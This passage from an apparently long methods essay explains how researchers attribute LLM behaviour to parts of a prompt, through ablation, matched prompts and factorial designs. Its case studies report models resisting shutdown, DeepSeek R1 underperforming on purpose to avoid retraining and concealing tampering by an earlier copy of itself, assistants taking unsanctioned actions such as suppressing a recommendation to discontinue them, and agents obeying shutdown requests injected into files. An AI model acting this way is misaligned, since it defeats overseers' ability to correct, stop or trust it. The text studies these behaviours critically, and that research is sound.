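The company also said that the line hurt coding quality in combination with other prompt changes. Removing the line from the full prompt can show that it does harm there, but not that the harm depends on the other changes. That would require also testing the line's effect without those changes, and the post does not report such a test. Removing the whole line also can't show whether the 25-word limit or the 100-word limit caused the harm.

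Three months later, in July 2026, Anthropic's *The new rules of context engineering for Claude 5 generation models* reported a much larger removal. The company had cut more than 80% of Claude Code's system prompt for models such as Claude Opus 5 and Claude Fable 5, with no measurable loss on its coding evaluations. Anthropic was right to test the shortened prompt as a whole, because a series of small leave-one-out effects could not have shown that so much text could be removed together.

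But Anthropic also replaced detailed rules about code comments with an instruction to match the surrounding code, and moved guidance on code review and verification into files that the model can load when needed. Some of the deleted text repeated instructions that also belonged in the tool descriptions. The evaluations therefore show that the new arrangement works about as well as the old one for coding, but they don't show how much effect the deleted lines had. The result also applies only to the newer models. Without the old rules, earlier models often wrote incorrect comments.

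### Making leave-one-out cheaper

Even with log-probabilities, leave-one-out takes one forward pass (a run of the text through the model) for every part. For a long prompt, this can take far more compute than generating the response did. Liu and colleagues combined several shortcuts and tested them mainly on a 70-billion-parameter Llama model, using questions about documents they had divided into about 40 to 50 parts.

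Caching is one way to speed up leave-one-out. A language model processes text from left to right, so removing a part of the prompt doesn't change the model's internal results for the text before it. Reusing those results from the full prompt avoids half of the computation in theory and made leave-one-out 1.6 times as fast in practice. The answers are identical to those without caching, apart from rounding.

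Hierarchical attribution reduces computation further by starting with large parts of the prompt. For a document with ten paragraphs of five sentences each, investigators remove each paragraph in turn and keep the two with the largest effects. They then remove each sentence in turn from a shortened document that contains only those two paragraphs. This takes 20 removals instead of 50, and half of them use a much shorter text.

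The method assumes that the effect of removing a paragraph is about equal to the sum of the effects of removing each of its sentences separately. On HotpotQA, a collection of questions about Wikipedia articles, the correlation between the two was 0.97. The assumption fails in the refund example, where the effects of removing the three parts separately add up to 14 points, but removing them together has an effect of 93 points. If the three parts were in different paragraphs, all three paragraphs would look unimportant, and the method could discard them before testing any sentence.

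A smaller model can also stand in for the large one by computing how probable the large model's response is with and without each part. On HotpotQA, the effects computed with an 8-billion-parameter model had a correlation of 0.94 with those from the 70-billion-parameter model. The correlation was 0.88 for a 1-billion-parameter model. Stand-ins from other model families were somewhat less accurate. The smaller model can instead produce a shortlist of parts for the large one to test. A shortlist of ten parts from the 8-billion-parameter model included 85% of those with unusually large effects.

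Together, the shortcuts can make leave-one-out more than 300 times as fast as the exact version and about 30 times as fast as generating the response. At that speed, its rankings agreed with human annotators' choices of important passages only about 10% less well than the exact version's did.

These methods all approximate leave-one-out effects, so parts that can replace each other still look unimportant. Liu and colleagues recommend removing duplicate passages first. That helps when a search system has retrieved the same text twice, but it would not help with the refund policy, the defect report and the instruction to please customers, which can replace each other but share no wording.

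*Learning to Attribute with Attention* (Cohen-Wang, Chuang and Madry, 2025) presents a method that attributes output without removing any part of a new prompt. It uses attention heads, the components of a language model that assign weights to earlier tokens as the model generates each new one. Averaging these weights over all heads identifies influential text well in some models and badly in others, because heads have different functions. When a model wrote that a football kicker had made three field goals, of 27, 21 and 25 yards, one head gave high weight to those distances in the source, while two others gave high weight to seemingly unrelated words.

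The method, AT2, learns how much to rely on each head:

score of part i = θ₁ × a₁(i) + θ₂ × a₂(i) + … + θₖ × aₖ(i)

Here aₕ(i) is the attention from head h to part i, averaged over the tokens of the response, θₕ is the learned coefficient for that head, and k is the number of heads. To learn the coefficients, Cohen-Wang and colleagues took 2,000 examples, removed many parts at random from each one in 32 different ways, and fitted the scores to the resulting changes in the response's probability. This takes about as much compute as 64,000 forward passes. Scoring a new response then takes less than half the time of one forward pass, and the scores are about as accurate as those from methods that need at least 32 passes. After about 2,000 responses, training and scoring together have used less compute than a method that needs 32 passes per response.

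AT2 needs access to the model's internal calculations, which providers of commercial models rarely allow. Its scores can also differ from leave-one-out effects, because its training removes about half of the parts at a time. In the refund example, removing the policy line causes a 7-point drop when the other two parts are present and an 88-point drop when both are absent.

*Sketching Language Models for Context Attribution* (Liaw, Mehta and colleagues, 2026) proved that the number of model evaluations needed to estimate every leave-one-out effect does not have to grow with the length of the prompt. The method gives each part of the prompt a dial that runs from 0 (fully present) to 1 (removed). A single calculation at the full prompt gives the slope of the outcome along every dial, and each slope is a first approximation of that part's effect. The method then estimates the curvature using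 random combinations of dials, and directly tests the parts with the largest expected errors.

The number of evaluations needed for an error of about ε grows in proportion to √(log(1/ε)) / ε. Liaw and colleagues proved that no algorithm with the same kind of access can improve on this by more than a constant factor. The accuracy guarantee requires the outcome to be stable, meaning that successive correction terms shrink quickly. In a small test with a 1-billion-parameter model and 12 passages, the first four terms shrank. They note that removing each passage directly may be faster for a prompt that short.

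## Changing one factor while holding the rest fixed

Ablation shows the effect of removing part of a prompt, but some factors can't be removed. For example, every product has a price, and every email has a recipient. To test such a factor, an investigator writes matched prompts, which differ only in the level of that factor, and runs each one the same number of times. Any difference in the outcome beyond random variation must then come from the edit.

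In *Why did my model do that?*, Aditya and Gerson varied the recipient of an email. They asked Kimi K2.5, an open-weight model, to improve a company's pitch to investors. A legal review in the company's files revealed that its main client used the product for surveillance of an ethnic minority. The model disclosed this in the email in 65% of runs, without being asked. When the researchers changed only the recipient, the rate ranged from 88% for the company's board to 11% for its landlords. It was 29% for a reporter and 23% for a regulator.

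Aditya and Gerson concluded from other edits that ethical concern about the surveillance was the main reason for disclosure. They concluded from the recipient test that the model was also trying to protect people with money at stake, because it told reporters and regulators much less often, although they are well placed to act on an abuse. That is plausible, but the recipients also differ in other ways. For example, investors expect a pitch to mention a company's risks, and landlords don't. The experiment shows that the recipient affects disclosure, but not which of these differences is responsible.

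### What else an edit changes

An edit can also change the prompt's length, its emphasis and what the model infers about facts the prompt leaves out. Suppose an investigator replaces "The zipper is stiff" in a refund request with "The zipper broke on my first trip and I missed my flight." The defect is now more serious, but the complaint is also longer, and the model may infer that the customer is angry or bought the suitcase recently. Any of these changes could make a refund more likely.

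Inferences are the hardest of these side effects to notice because they don't appear in the prompt. In *The Challenge of Using LLMs to Simulate Human Behavior*, Gui and Toubia (2023) found them in simulated shoppers. For each of 40 products, they gave GPT-4o mini 11 different current prices, from zero to twice the regular price, and had it fill in facts that the prompt left out. When the current price was higher, the model gave higher prices for the customer's last purchase and for a competing product, and a longer time until the product expired. These facts often go together in real shops, but an experiment on price should hold them constant.

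Gui and Toubia then asked the model whether a customer would buy each product at each price. The simulated customers bought more as the price rose from zero, then less as it rose further. Leaving out the price of zero did not remove this pattern. But in a survey of about 1,000 Americans, purchases fell as prices rose.

The difference between setting a price and merely observing it can be written in the notation of causal inference, where do(price) means that someone sets the price independently of everything else, and u stands for the unstated facts:

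P(buy | do(price)) = Σᵤ P(buy | price, u) × P(u)

P(buy | price) = Σᵤ P(buy | price, u) × P(u | price)

The experimenter wants the first quantity, but the model may estimate the second, in which the unstated facts vary with the price. Suppose that a rival drink costs either $2 or $4, and that customers buy the main drink at these invented rates:

| Price of the drink | Rival costs $2 | Rival costs $4 |
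|---|---|---|
| $2 | 70% | 90% |
| $4 | 20% | 70% |

If the rival's two possible prices are equally likely whatever the drink costs, raising the drink's price from $2 to $4 lowers purchases from 80% to 45%, a drop of 35 percentage points. If the model instead assigns a 90% probability to the rival costing the same as the drink, purchases fall from 72% to 65%, a drop of only 7 points.

Gui and Toubia argue that a better model would not solve this problem, because the prompt is ambiguous. It could describe a shop that happens to charge $4 or an experimenter who set the price at $4. These two readings have different correct answers, so an answer that is right for one is wrong for the other.

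If a company wants to know how changing a line will affect its assistant, the inferences are part of the effect, and matched prompts measure that effect correctly. But the inferences become a problem when someone attributes the output to the particular fact that the line describes.

### Isolating the intended change

An investigator can limit these inferences by stating the relevant facts, such as the suitcase's price and the date of purchase, in both prompts. However, the model can then give those facts too much weight. In a simulation of Coca-Cola purchases, Gui and Toubia added the price of a competing product. The simulated customers then bought Coke only if it cost no more than the competitor, whereas real shoppers often don't compare prices so strictly. In another test, they described real survey participants to the model in increasing detail, from 14 characteristics to 30, and the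 prediction error fell and then rose.

Gui and Toubia therefore recommend revealing the experiment's design. In their revised prompt, they said that the price was random, gave its range and explained that each customer saw only one price. This reduced the error for every GPT model they tested, by between 1% and more than 60%. For GPT-4o mini, the average error in the probability of a purchase fell from 0.532 to 0.397, which is still large.

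This comparison also changed more than one thing. The original prompt told the model that it was a customer, while the revised prompt told it that it was an expert in predicting customers' behavior, so some of the improvement may have come from the new role. Revealing the design works better for predicting other people's behavior than for testing an assistant's own, since a model that knows it is in an experiment may behave differently.

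Using several wordings for each level guards against the side effects of any one wording. If five descriptions of a serious defect all make refunds more common, and they differ in length, tone and detail, the most likely explanation is the seriousness of the defect. This only works if the wordings really differ. Gerson and Aditya, in *How to design environments for understanding model motives*, tested DeepSeek R1 on arithmetic after it read that a score above 50% would prevent its deployment and lead to training that removed the skill. R1 scored 50% or less in about 60% of runs, although it could normally do much better. In its written reasoning, the model often concluded that the user wanted a low score, so what looked like self-preservation may have been an attempt to do what the user wanted.

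Gerson and Aditya tested two edits meant to clarify the user's intent, which lowered the rate to 6.5% and 4.2%. They concluded that confusion fully explained the low scores. But both edits also removed the same sentence about deployment and made the document longer. One marked the section on consequences as for developers only, and the other moved it into a list of past changes at the end. Both edits could have made the consequences less prominent, which might also raise the scores of a model acting out of self-preservation. The results are good evidence that the original wording affected the scores, but weaker evidence against self-preservation as a cause.

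When the factor is a document's content, a placebo edit can substitute an ordinary document instead of paraphrasing the original. When Aditya and Gerson replaced the surveillance material in the legal review with unremarkable content, disclosures fell from 65% to zero. The presence of a legal review alone therefore did not explain the disclosures.

It also helps to check how the model interpreted the edit. In another of their experiments, R1 found a note in which an earlier copy of itself admitted making a test too easy, to keep its abilities from being used in autonomous weapons. Asked later whether it had noticed anything suspicious, R1 concealed the tampering in 46.9% of runs. When the researchers attributed the tampering to a whistleblowing developer instead, the rate fell to 7.4%. R1 might have been staying consistent with its earlier copy, or it might have found a note from itself more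 believable. But it expressed doubt about the note at similar rates in the two versions (12.2% and 16.6%), so a difference in credibility probably doesn't explain the drop.

They also checked that R1 understood the question. When the note said that the earlier copy had changed the test for fun, R1 failed to report it in only 1 of 86 runs. The high rate in the original version therefore did not come from R1 treating the note as outside the scope of the question.

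A model's written reasoning does not always faithfully explain why it acted. *Model Incrimination*, a 2026 paper with similar methods, therefore uses the reasoning to form hypotheses, tests them by changing the environment, and looks for agreement among independent experiments.

According to Aditya and Gerson, an edit rarely works as intended on the first try, so investigators have to read the results and revise it. But someone who keeps revising a prompt until a behavior disappears may end up with a wording that works for reasons unrelated to the hypothesis. Testing the final wording on a model not used in the revisions is a useful check.

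### Searching for the change automatically

Matched prompts require someone to suspect a factor in advance. Goethals, Provost and Sedoc (2026), in *Prompt-Counterfactual Explanations for Generative AI System Behavior*, present an algorithm that searches for such factors. A classifier scores the output for a property such as toxicity. A prompt-counterfactual explanation is a set of parts of the prompt for which hiding the whole set moves the score across a chosen threshold, but hiding only some of the set does not.

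For a property that someone wants to reduce, the algorithm works as follows:

1. Run the full prompt several times, classify the outputs and combine the results into a score, such as the share of toxic outputs. If the score is not above the threshold, stop.
2. Replace one part of the prompt with underscores, run the prompt again and record the new score. Do this for every part.
3. Record as an explanation each part that brings the score below the threshold by itself.
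4. Combine the remaining parts into sets and test the smallest sets first.
5. When a set brings the score below the threshold, record it and skip all larger sets that contain it. Stop after finding enough explanations or running out of time.

In the refund example, suppose the threshold is a refund rate of 50%. Hiding any one of the three parts leaves the rate at 88% or more, so the algorithm moves on to pairs. Hiding the policy line and the instruction to please customers lowers the rate to 6%, and hiding the policy line and the defect report lowers it to 4%, so both pairs are explanations. Hiding the instruction and the defect report is not enough, because the policy line alone produces refunds in 90% of runs.

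Goethals and colleagues illustrate the role of the threshold with the prompt "Create a horrible short story about a dog." They ran it 100 times on GPT-2, an early language model, and the stories' average sentiment was negative. Without the word "horrible", the average was positive, so that word is an explanation if the goal is a positive average. But many of the new stories were still negative, so removing "horrible" might not have been enough if the goal had been to make very negative stories rare.

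Other explanations are harder to believe. OLMo, a small model, wrote 10 articles from a headline about Robert F. Kennedy Jr. challenging Donald Trump to a debate, and a classifier labeled 8 of them right-leaning. Replacing "Trump" with underscores reduced this to 0 of 10, but replacing the word "to" reduced it to 1 of 10. Since "to" has no political content, the underscores may have changed how the model continued the headline, and the algorithm has no control to test for this.

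A comparison in the same paper shows why a placebo matters. Goethals and colleagues identified sentences that gave stories a negative tone and had another model paraphrase them, which lowered the average negative score from 0.39 to 0.28. Paraphrasing the same number of randomly chosen sentences lowered it to 0.31, so most of the improvement did not depend on choosing the right sentences. The comparison somewhat understates the value of the explanations, because the random choice was also part of an explanation in 31.6% of cases.

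Chance can produce false explanations too. In the toxicity tests, the threshold was 5 toxic outputs in 100. If a prompt produces toxic text 6% of the time, hiding a word that has no effect will still bring the count below 5 about 28% of the time. A search that tests every word will often find one that crosses the threshold by chance, so investigators should confirm each explanation with new runs.

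Predictions about new prompts are stronger evidence. Goethals and colleagues took the 20 words most often implicated in right-leaning articles and selected 100 new headlines containing many of them. OLMo's articles were right-leaning 49.8% of the time, compared with 38.3% for randomly chosen headlines. Replacing the words with synonyms lowered the rate to 31.4%. They did not replace other words for comparison, so some of that reduction may have come from rewording itself.

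The method also depends on the accuracy of the classifier, and long prompts require many runs. A prompt with 40 parts contains 780 pairs, each of which needs several runs. If the model behaves a certain way whatever the prompt contains, the algorithm will find no explanation, although this suggests that the cause lies in the model's training or elsewhere in the system.

### The shutdown experiments

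The difficulty of changing only one factor is central to a dispute about why some AI models resist shutdown. Palisade Research, an AI safety organization, gave models a series of simple math problems. Partway through, it told them in a message that requesting the next problem would shut down the computer. Some models interfered with the shutdown mechanism and kept working. They may have been trying to preserve themselves, or they may have prioritized the instruction to finish the problems over allowing the shutdown.

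*Incomplete Tasks Induce Shutdown Resistance in Some Frontier LLMs* (Schlatter, Weinstein-Raun and Ladish, 2026) reports Palisade's results from more than 100,000 trials on 13 models. Resistance varied widely among the models and depended on the strength, clarity and position of the instruction to allow shutdown. Models were consistently less likely to obey the instruction when it was in the system prompt than when it was in the user's message, which surprised the researchers. Some models interfered with shutdown in up to 97% of trials even when explicitly instructed not to.

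Google DeepMind's *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity?* describes a similar experiment with Gemini 2.5 Pro. The researchers ran each version 1,000 times and measured how often the model accepted shutdown by immediately requesting the next problem.

| Version | Immediate compliance |
|---|---|
| No advance warning | 7% |
| Warning that a shutdown may come and that the model must allow it | 84% |
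| Statement that allowing shutdown takes priority over all other instructions | 100% |
| Same priority, plus a statement that a newer model will replace this one | 100% |
| No advance warning, but the shutdown comes after the task is finished | 100% |

With no failures in 1,000 runs, the true failure rate is probably below 0.3%. The last three versions also eliminated resistance in OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini, with 500 runs each. The researchers had not used those models to write the instructions, so the result was not specific to Gemini. They concluded that ambiguous instructions were a simpler explanation for the behavior than a survival drive.

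However, the edit that raised compliance from 84% to 100% both gave shutdown priority and told the model to keep requesting the next problem. The researchers added the second instruction because Gemini sometimes tried to accept a shutdown by doing nothing, which their measure counted as a failure. Some of the improvement may therefore have come from telling the model how to comply. Testing each addition separately would have shown how much each contributed.

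The two teams also counted different things. Palisade counted only successful interference with the shutdown mechanism, while Google DeepMind counted every response other than immediate compliance. Without a warning, Gemini failed to comply in 93% of runs, but these included many attempts to save its work or submit its answers early, so the figure can't be compared with Palisade's 97%.

Palisade had also tried to make clear that shutdown took priority, but its wordings reduced resistance without eliminating it. Google DeepMind tested those wordings in its own environment, where they worked less well than the ones it had written. Both teams meant to change the same factor, so the difference shows the danger of relying on one wording. The evidence supports the claim that clearer instructions greatly reduce resistance, but not that any clear statement of priority will end it.

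The 100% compliance rate with the replacement warning is weaker evidence against self-preservation than it seems. The researchers added the warning only to a prompt that already had an overriding instruction to allow shutdown, which could have hidden a modest preference for survival. Adding it to the version with 84% compliance would have been a more sensitive test. In Palisade's own tests, a warning that the model would never run again did increase resistance. The models may also have taken such warnings as part of a game. Gemini often reasoned that the shutdown might be a puzzle it was supposed to solve.

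A commenter on Google DeepMind's post objected that overriding a motive with an instruction does not show that the motive was absent. On this view, a model can work out that a shutdown would prevent it from finishing its task, yet give more weight to an explicit order to allow the shutdown. Researchers have long worried about such reasoning because staying in operation is useful for almost any goal. The commenter doubted that developers could keep adding instructions to block every harmful action that such reasoning might lead to.

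The authors replied that they had not ruled out a general drive for self-preservation. They said the experiment no longer provided much evidence for one, since a drive to finish the assigned task, combined with unclear priorities, was enough to explain the results. They also distinguished between a goal that a user gives a model in a prompt and a goal that the model carries from one situation to another. They found the second more worrying because users could not remove it by changing their instructions. The commenter thought this distinction mattered less, because a model could rediscover the value of avoiding shutdown with each new task.

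The objection is sound about the priority instruction. Unclear priorities were a but-for cause of the resistance, but not necessarily the only one. The test with the shutdown after the task is more informative because it used no overriding instruction. A model that strongly preferred to keep running for its own sake should have resisted there too, and none did. This does not settle whether the models resisted in the original version because they recognized that a shutdown would stop them from finishing. The two sides largely agreed on that point. Gerson and Aditya go too far in citing the case as showing that the behavior was "not self-preservation", since Google DeepMind allowed for a mild preference of that kind.

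### Shutdown requests to newer models

*ShutdownMod* (Biyani, Luyasu and colleagues, 2026) tested seven newer models by inserting shutdown requests into recordings of AI agents at work, taken from two programming benchmarks and from real developers' sessions. The study used six wordings of the request and ten positions in each recording, for a total of 63,000 tests. The models could check a digital signature to find out whether a request came from a trusted operator.

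Most models nearly always stopped. The non-compliance rate was 0.8% on one benchmark, 3.6% on the other, and 1.4% in the developers' sessions. OpenAI's GPT-5.6-Sol and Anthropic's Fable 5 stayed at or below 0.3% in all three settings. The highest rate was 11.7%, for Qwen 3.8 27B on one benchmark. These tests measured whether a model stopped when asked, not whether it would interfere with a shutdown mechanism, so the rates are not comparable with Palisade's.

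The surrounding instructions still had a large effect. In a smaller set of tests without the verification system, Fable 5's rate on the same benchmark rose from 0% to 23.0%, and Qwen's from 11.7% to 47.5%. A model that can't verify a request has to infer who sent it. But this comparison also changed several things at once, because the version with verification identified the trusted operator and included a reminder to check each request. The reminder alone may have made the requests harder to overlook. In 77% of the non-compliant responses without verification, the model failed to stop without refusing or postponing the shutdown.

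The wording also affected compliance. Without verification, non-compliance was highest, at 20.6% and 31.1% on the two benchmarks, when a warning that the agent had nearly used up its budget came before the order to stop. It was lowest, at 0.9% and 3.1%, when the order came from a human overseer. In the main tests, one model treated the budget warning as a reason to finish quickly.

Other failures came from confusion about how to comply, as in Google DeepMind's experiment. In 18.5% of the non-compliant responses in the developers' sessions, the model agreed to stop but chose the command to postpone the shutdown. Uncertainty about the sender can't explain all the rest, because 60.8% of the non-compliant responses in those sessions came after the system had confirmed the request was genuine.

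An agent can also err by stopping. Biyani and colleagues also hid unauthorized shutdown requests, which the agents again could not verify, in files and data that the agents read during their work. Gemini 3.1 Pro stopped for 26 of 32 such requests, Fable 5 for one and Qwen for none. A model can therefore have a low rate of non-compliance with genuine requests because it readily obeys any text that asks it to stop.

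## Varying several factors together

Changing one factor at a time measures each factor's effect with the rest of the prompt held fixed, and that effect can be very different when other parts of the prompt change. In the refund example, the instruction to please customers has almost no effect unless the customer also reports a defect. A factorial experiment can detect this because it tests combinations of factors.

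### Full factorial designs

A full factorial design tests every combination of factor levels, so each added two-level factor doubles the number of prompts. *Factorial clinical trials in the presence and absence of plausible statistical interactions* (Walwyn, Kingkaew and colleagues, 2026) traces the theory of factorial designs to the statisticians Fisher and Yates, who developed it for agricultural research.

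One of Fisher's arguments for varying factors together was efficiency. Suppose an investigator can do 800 runs. Testing three additions to a basic prompt separately takes four prompts with 200 runs each, so each comparison uses 400 runs. If the investigator instead does 100 runs on each of the 8 combinations, half of the runs include any given addition and half don't, so all 800 runs help estimate each main effect. Fisher put more weight on another advantage, that a result is more general if it holds while the other conditions vary.

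In the refund example, the instruction to please customers (A) has a different effect in each of the four possible combinations of the defect report (B) and the policy line (C):

| Other factors present | Refund rate without A | Refund rate with A | Effect of A in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2% | 4% | 2 |
| B | 6% | 88% | 82 |
| C | 90% | 91% | 1 |
| B and C | 92% | 95% | 3 |

The main effect of A is the average of the last column, 22 percentage points. The same calculation gives 23.5 points for B and 67 for C. But the effect of A is far from 22 points in all four settings, so the main effect alone would mislead anyone deciding whether to delete the instruction.

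The interaction of A and B is the effect of A when B is present minus its effect when B is absent:

without C: 82 − 2 = 80 points

with C: 3 − 1 = 2 points

A three-way interaction is how much a two-way interaction changes when a third factor is added. Here the interaction between A and B is 80 points without the policy line and 2 points with it, so the three-way interaction is 2 − 80 = −78 points. The assistant already offers refunds in 90% of runs when only the policy line is present, so A and B can add at most 10 points.

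Some published interactions are smaller only because they use a different convention. Yates defined a two-way interaction as half the difference between the two effects, which would make the interaction of A and B 40 points without C and 1 point with it. He then halved the difference between those two numbers to get the three-way interaction, which would be −19.5 points instead of −78.

### Testing a fraction of the combinations

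A fractional factorial design tests a balanced selection of the combinations. This saves runs but makes some effects impossible to tell apart, which statisticians call aliasing. The refund table can be split into two balanced halves, one with the prompts that contain one or three of the factors, and the other with the prompts that contain none or two. The halves give very different main effects, in percentage points:

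| Prompts tested | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| One or three factors present | 1.5 | 3.5 | 87.5 |
| None or two factors present | 42.5 | 43.5 | 46.5 |
| All eight | 22 | 23.5 | 67 |

In the first half, prompts with A contain either both B and C or neither, and prompts without A contain exactly one of them. Comparing prompts with and without A therefore also measures the interaction of B and C. That interaction averages −41 points, or −20.5 by Yates's convention, so the estimate of A's effect is 22 − 20.5 = 1.5 points, which is misleadingly low. The estimate from the second half is too high by the same amount.

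A design's resolution describes which effects the design can separate. Both halves of the refund table have Resolution III, so main effects are aliased with two-way interactions. A Resolution IV design separates main effects from two-way interactions but aliases some two-way interactions with one another. According to *Probabilistic Factorial Experimental Design for Combinatorial Interventions* (2025), Resolution V also separates the two-way interactions from one another, and investigators with little prior knowledge usually assume that interactions among many factors are small. The refund table's three-way interaction of −78 points badly violates that assumption.

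Walwyn and colleagues describe a trial that tested 32 of the 64 combinations of six changes to feedback reports on 638 clinicians, managers and audit staff. The investigators wanted to screen out changes that clearly didn't work, and testing only a fraction of the combinations suits that purpose. *Do Frontier Model Ingredients Add Up?* (2026) tested 16 of 32 combinations of changes to how a language model is built, and identifies aliasing as an important limit of the design.

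*Auto-Configuring Scientific Simulators with Lightweight Coding-Agent Adapters* (Ho, Liu and colleagues, 2026) used a Resolution IV design to test four additions to a programming agent that writes input files for scientific software: a document search, a mandatory check before the agent finishes, an optional checking tool, and a reference sheet in the system prompt. The design covered 8 of the 16 possible combinations. On a quality scale from 0 to 1, the search lowered scores by 0.037 on average, and none of the other three additions had a main effect larger than about 0.011.

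Ho and colleagues' design could not separate some interactions. For example, a difference of −0.010 in one comparison could come from an interaction between the search and the mandatory check, or from one between the checking tool and the reference sheet. They also ran a ninth combination, with everything except the search. The main effects predict a score of about 0.923 for it, and three runs averaged 0.911, with a standard deviation of 0.018. Testing a combination left out of the fraction takes few runs and can reveal large interactions, but this test found none.

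Some designs are suitable only for estimating main effects. *TCARD* (2026) screened 15 possible prompt components, using exactly three in each prompt. There are 455 such prompts, and the study's budget covered 21 for each design. Those 21 prompts contain at most 63 of the 105 possible pairs of components, so at least 42 pairs never appear and the experiment can't measure their interactions.

### Sampling combinations at random

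Instead of selecting a fraction in advance, an investigator can choose each factor's level at random for every run, then estimate the effects with a regression. This is convenient when factors have many levels, and with enough runs no two effects remain completely aliased. For yes-or-no outcomes, the usual choice is logistic regression, which adds up effects on the log-odds, the logarithm of the odds. For two factors that are each 1 when present and 0 when absent:

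log-odds of the outcome = b + β₁A + β₂B + β₃AB

Here b is the log-odds with neither factor present, β₁ and β₂ are the effects of each factor alone, and β₃ is the interaction. Leaving out the last term means assuming that each factor multiplies the odds by the same amount whether or not the other is present.

That assumption can produce poor predictions. Logistic regression with no interaction terms, fitted to equal numbers of runs on all eight refund prompts, predicts a refund rate of about 67% for A and B together, but the true rate is 88%. For A alone it predicts 14%, but the true rate is 4%. Adding up main effects in percentage points does worse, giving 48% for A and B together and an impossible 115% for all three.

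Including every interaction is rarely practical, because 12 factors have 66 pairs and 220 sets of three. *Are LLMs Vulnerable to Preference-Undermining Attacks (PUA)?* (2026) included only the interactions that its question required. Its regression estimates how the effects of four manipulative prompt features depend on the objective in the system prompt, but it leaves out interactions among the four features.

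Extra terms can also fit noise. *More Is Not Always Better* (2026) tested all 32 combinations of five components of an AI agent. An equation with only main effects explained 91.6% of the variation in average scores, and adding interaction terms for all ten pairs of components raised this to 93.7%. But when the researchers predicted each combination's score from the other 31, the simpler equation explained 87.2% of the variation and the larger one 74.8%. Their conclusion that practitioners can judge each component independently goes too far, because ten interactions are hard to estimate from 32 averages, and one of them could be large even if including all ten makes predictions worse.

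Other studies have also found that effects mostly add up. In *Model Hypnosis* (2026), small cues in a prompt had largely additive effects on the log-odds scale. *Retrieval Augmented Generation Compositionality* (2026) tested 167 configurations of systems that retrieve documents for a language model. The researchers predicted in advance that two-way interactions would account for at least 20% of the variation in how faithful the answers were to the documents. The results did not confirm this, although one of the 28 pairs of factors had a large interaction. Main effects are therefore a reasonable starting point for screening many factors, but investigators should directly test any two factors that could plausibly substitute for each other or work only together.

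### Interactions depend on the scale

Two factors can interact in percentage points but not in log-odds, or the reverse. Suppose an outcome occurs in 2% of runs with neither factor, 4% with either one alone, and 8% with both. The first factor adds 2 points when the second is absent and 4 when it is present, so the interaction is 2 points. But the first factor roughly doubles the odds in both cases, with odds ratios of 2.04 and 2.09, so the interaction in log-odds is only about 0.02.

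The opposite happens with rates of 50%, 70%, 70% and 90%. Each factor always adds 20 points, so there is no interaction in percentage points. But the first factor multiplies the odds by 2.3 without the second and by 3.9 with it.

In the refund example, A and B interact strongly on both scales. Without the policy line, the instruction to please customers multiplies the odds of a refund by 2 if there is no defect report and by 115 if there is one. When a factor's effect reverses direction depending on another factor, the two also interact on both scales, because a higher probability always means higher odds.

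Either scale can be appropriate, so a study should report the rate for every combination, which lets readers calculate the interaction on both.

### Why interactions need more runs

A main effect compares two halves of the data, while an interaction compares two differences, each with its own random error. If N runs are split evenly over the four combinations of two factors, and σ is the standard deviation of a single run, the standard errors are:

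main effect: 2σ / √N

interaction: 4σ / √N

The standard error of an interaction is twice that of a main effect, so measuring an interaction as precisely takes four times as many runs. At rates near 50%, detecting a main effect of 10 points with 80% power takes about 770 runs in total. Detecting a two-way interaction of 10 points takes about 3,070, and one of 5 points takes about 12,300. A three-way interaction of 10 points also takes about 12,300.

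Yates wrote that a factorial experiment measures main effects and interactions with equal precision. This is true when interactions are halved, as his were, but halving an interaction also halves its standard error, so the number of runs needed to detect the interaction stays the same.

*Relational Intervention During Functional Collapse in Large Language Models* (Santana and Vico, 2026) illustrates the difficulty. Santana and Vico gave a small model a broken tool and, after repeated failures, sent it a message. The content was either technical or reassuring, and the style was either impersonal or first-person. They tested each version on 50 tasks. With technical content, the model gave up on 8% of tasks after an impersonal message and 12% after a first-person one. With reassuring content, the rates were 14% and 36%.

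The interaction is (36 − 14) − (12 − 8) = 18 points, which is large, but its standard error is about 10 points if the runs are independent. Santana and Vico tested the interaction by comparing how many times the model tried the tool on matched tasks, and got a p-value of 0.046. They concluded that the effect requires both reassuring content and a first-person style. That is plausible, but the p-value is so close to the usual 0.05 threshold that the experiment needs to be repeated with more tasks.

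### Rates at 0% and 100%

More runs don't help much when an outcome never happens or always happens. A factor can't lower a rate that is already 0%, so an experiment can't show whether it would have had an effect at a higher starting rate. The log-odds of 0% and 100% are infinite, so ordinary logistic regression has no finite estimate for some effects.

Wang (2026), in *Persistent Semantic Entities in Tool-Augmented LLM Systems*, tested how unwanted content persists in AI agents by turning three mechanisms on and off in all eight combinations, with about 20 runs of each combination on each of two models. One mechanism, name binding, connects a tool's name to the code that runs when the agent calls it. All four combinations without name binding had contamination rates of 0% for both models. With name binding, the rates ranged from 70% to 100% for one model and from 45% to 50% for the other.

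These results can't show whether the other two mechanisms interact when name binding is off. A true rate of 14% would still produce no cases in 20 runs about 5% of the time, so the true rates behind the four zeros could be quite different. The pattern also comes partly from the experiment's design, because turning off name binding removed the route by which the content entered the system. Wang therefore did not estimate any interactions. The paper also withdraws an interaction statistic that earlier versions reported from a separate experiment, because the data from that experiment's individual runs had not been released.

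Choosing a task or baseline prompt that gives intermediate rates makes interactions easier to measure, but searching for such a prompt can bias the results.

### The UK AI Security Institute's study

Järviniemi and colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute used random sampling to study what leads AI models to take actions that violate norms or their users' intentions. They built 11 test environments. In one, an assistant that selects messages for a chief executive can suppress a recommendation to discontinue the assistant. They varied 12 factors in each environment, with a few exceptions where a factor didn't fit, and collected 628,653 samples across 23 models.

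Six of the factors were strategic, meaning that they affected whether the action would serve a goal the model might have. These included a conflict between the AI's goals and those of the people in the scenario, a threat to replace the AI, and human review of its actions. The six non-strategic factors included instructions to avoid misaligned behavior, the amount of irrelevant content, and the date. Their main equation was:

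P(unsanctioned action) = 1 / (1 + exp(−b − c₁(F₁) − … − c₁₂(F₁₂)))

F₁ to F₁₂ are the levels of the 12 factors, and cᵢ(Fᵢ) is the amount each level adds to the log-odds. The constant b sets the starting rate, and the researchers used a separate b for each model and environment when they analyzed several together.

In UK AISI's *How do environmental factors impact AI behaviour?*, the largest effects on unsanctioned behavior came from giving the AI a goal, creating a goal conflict, telling it not to do things people would disapprove of, and telling it either to act independently or to consult humans. Goal instructions and goal conflict each changed the rate of unsanctioned behavior by a factor of roughly 1.5. Where either had a large effect, it increased the behavior 92% of the time. Whether the action would achieve its purpose made little difference, which is some evidence against the view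 that models were carefully calculating consequences.

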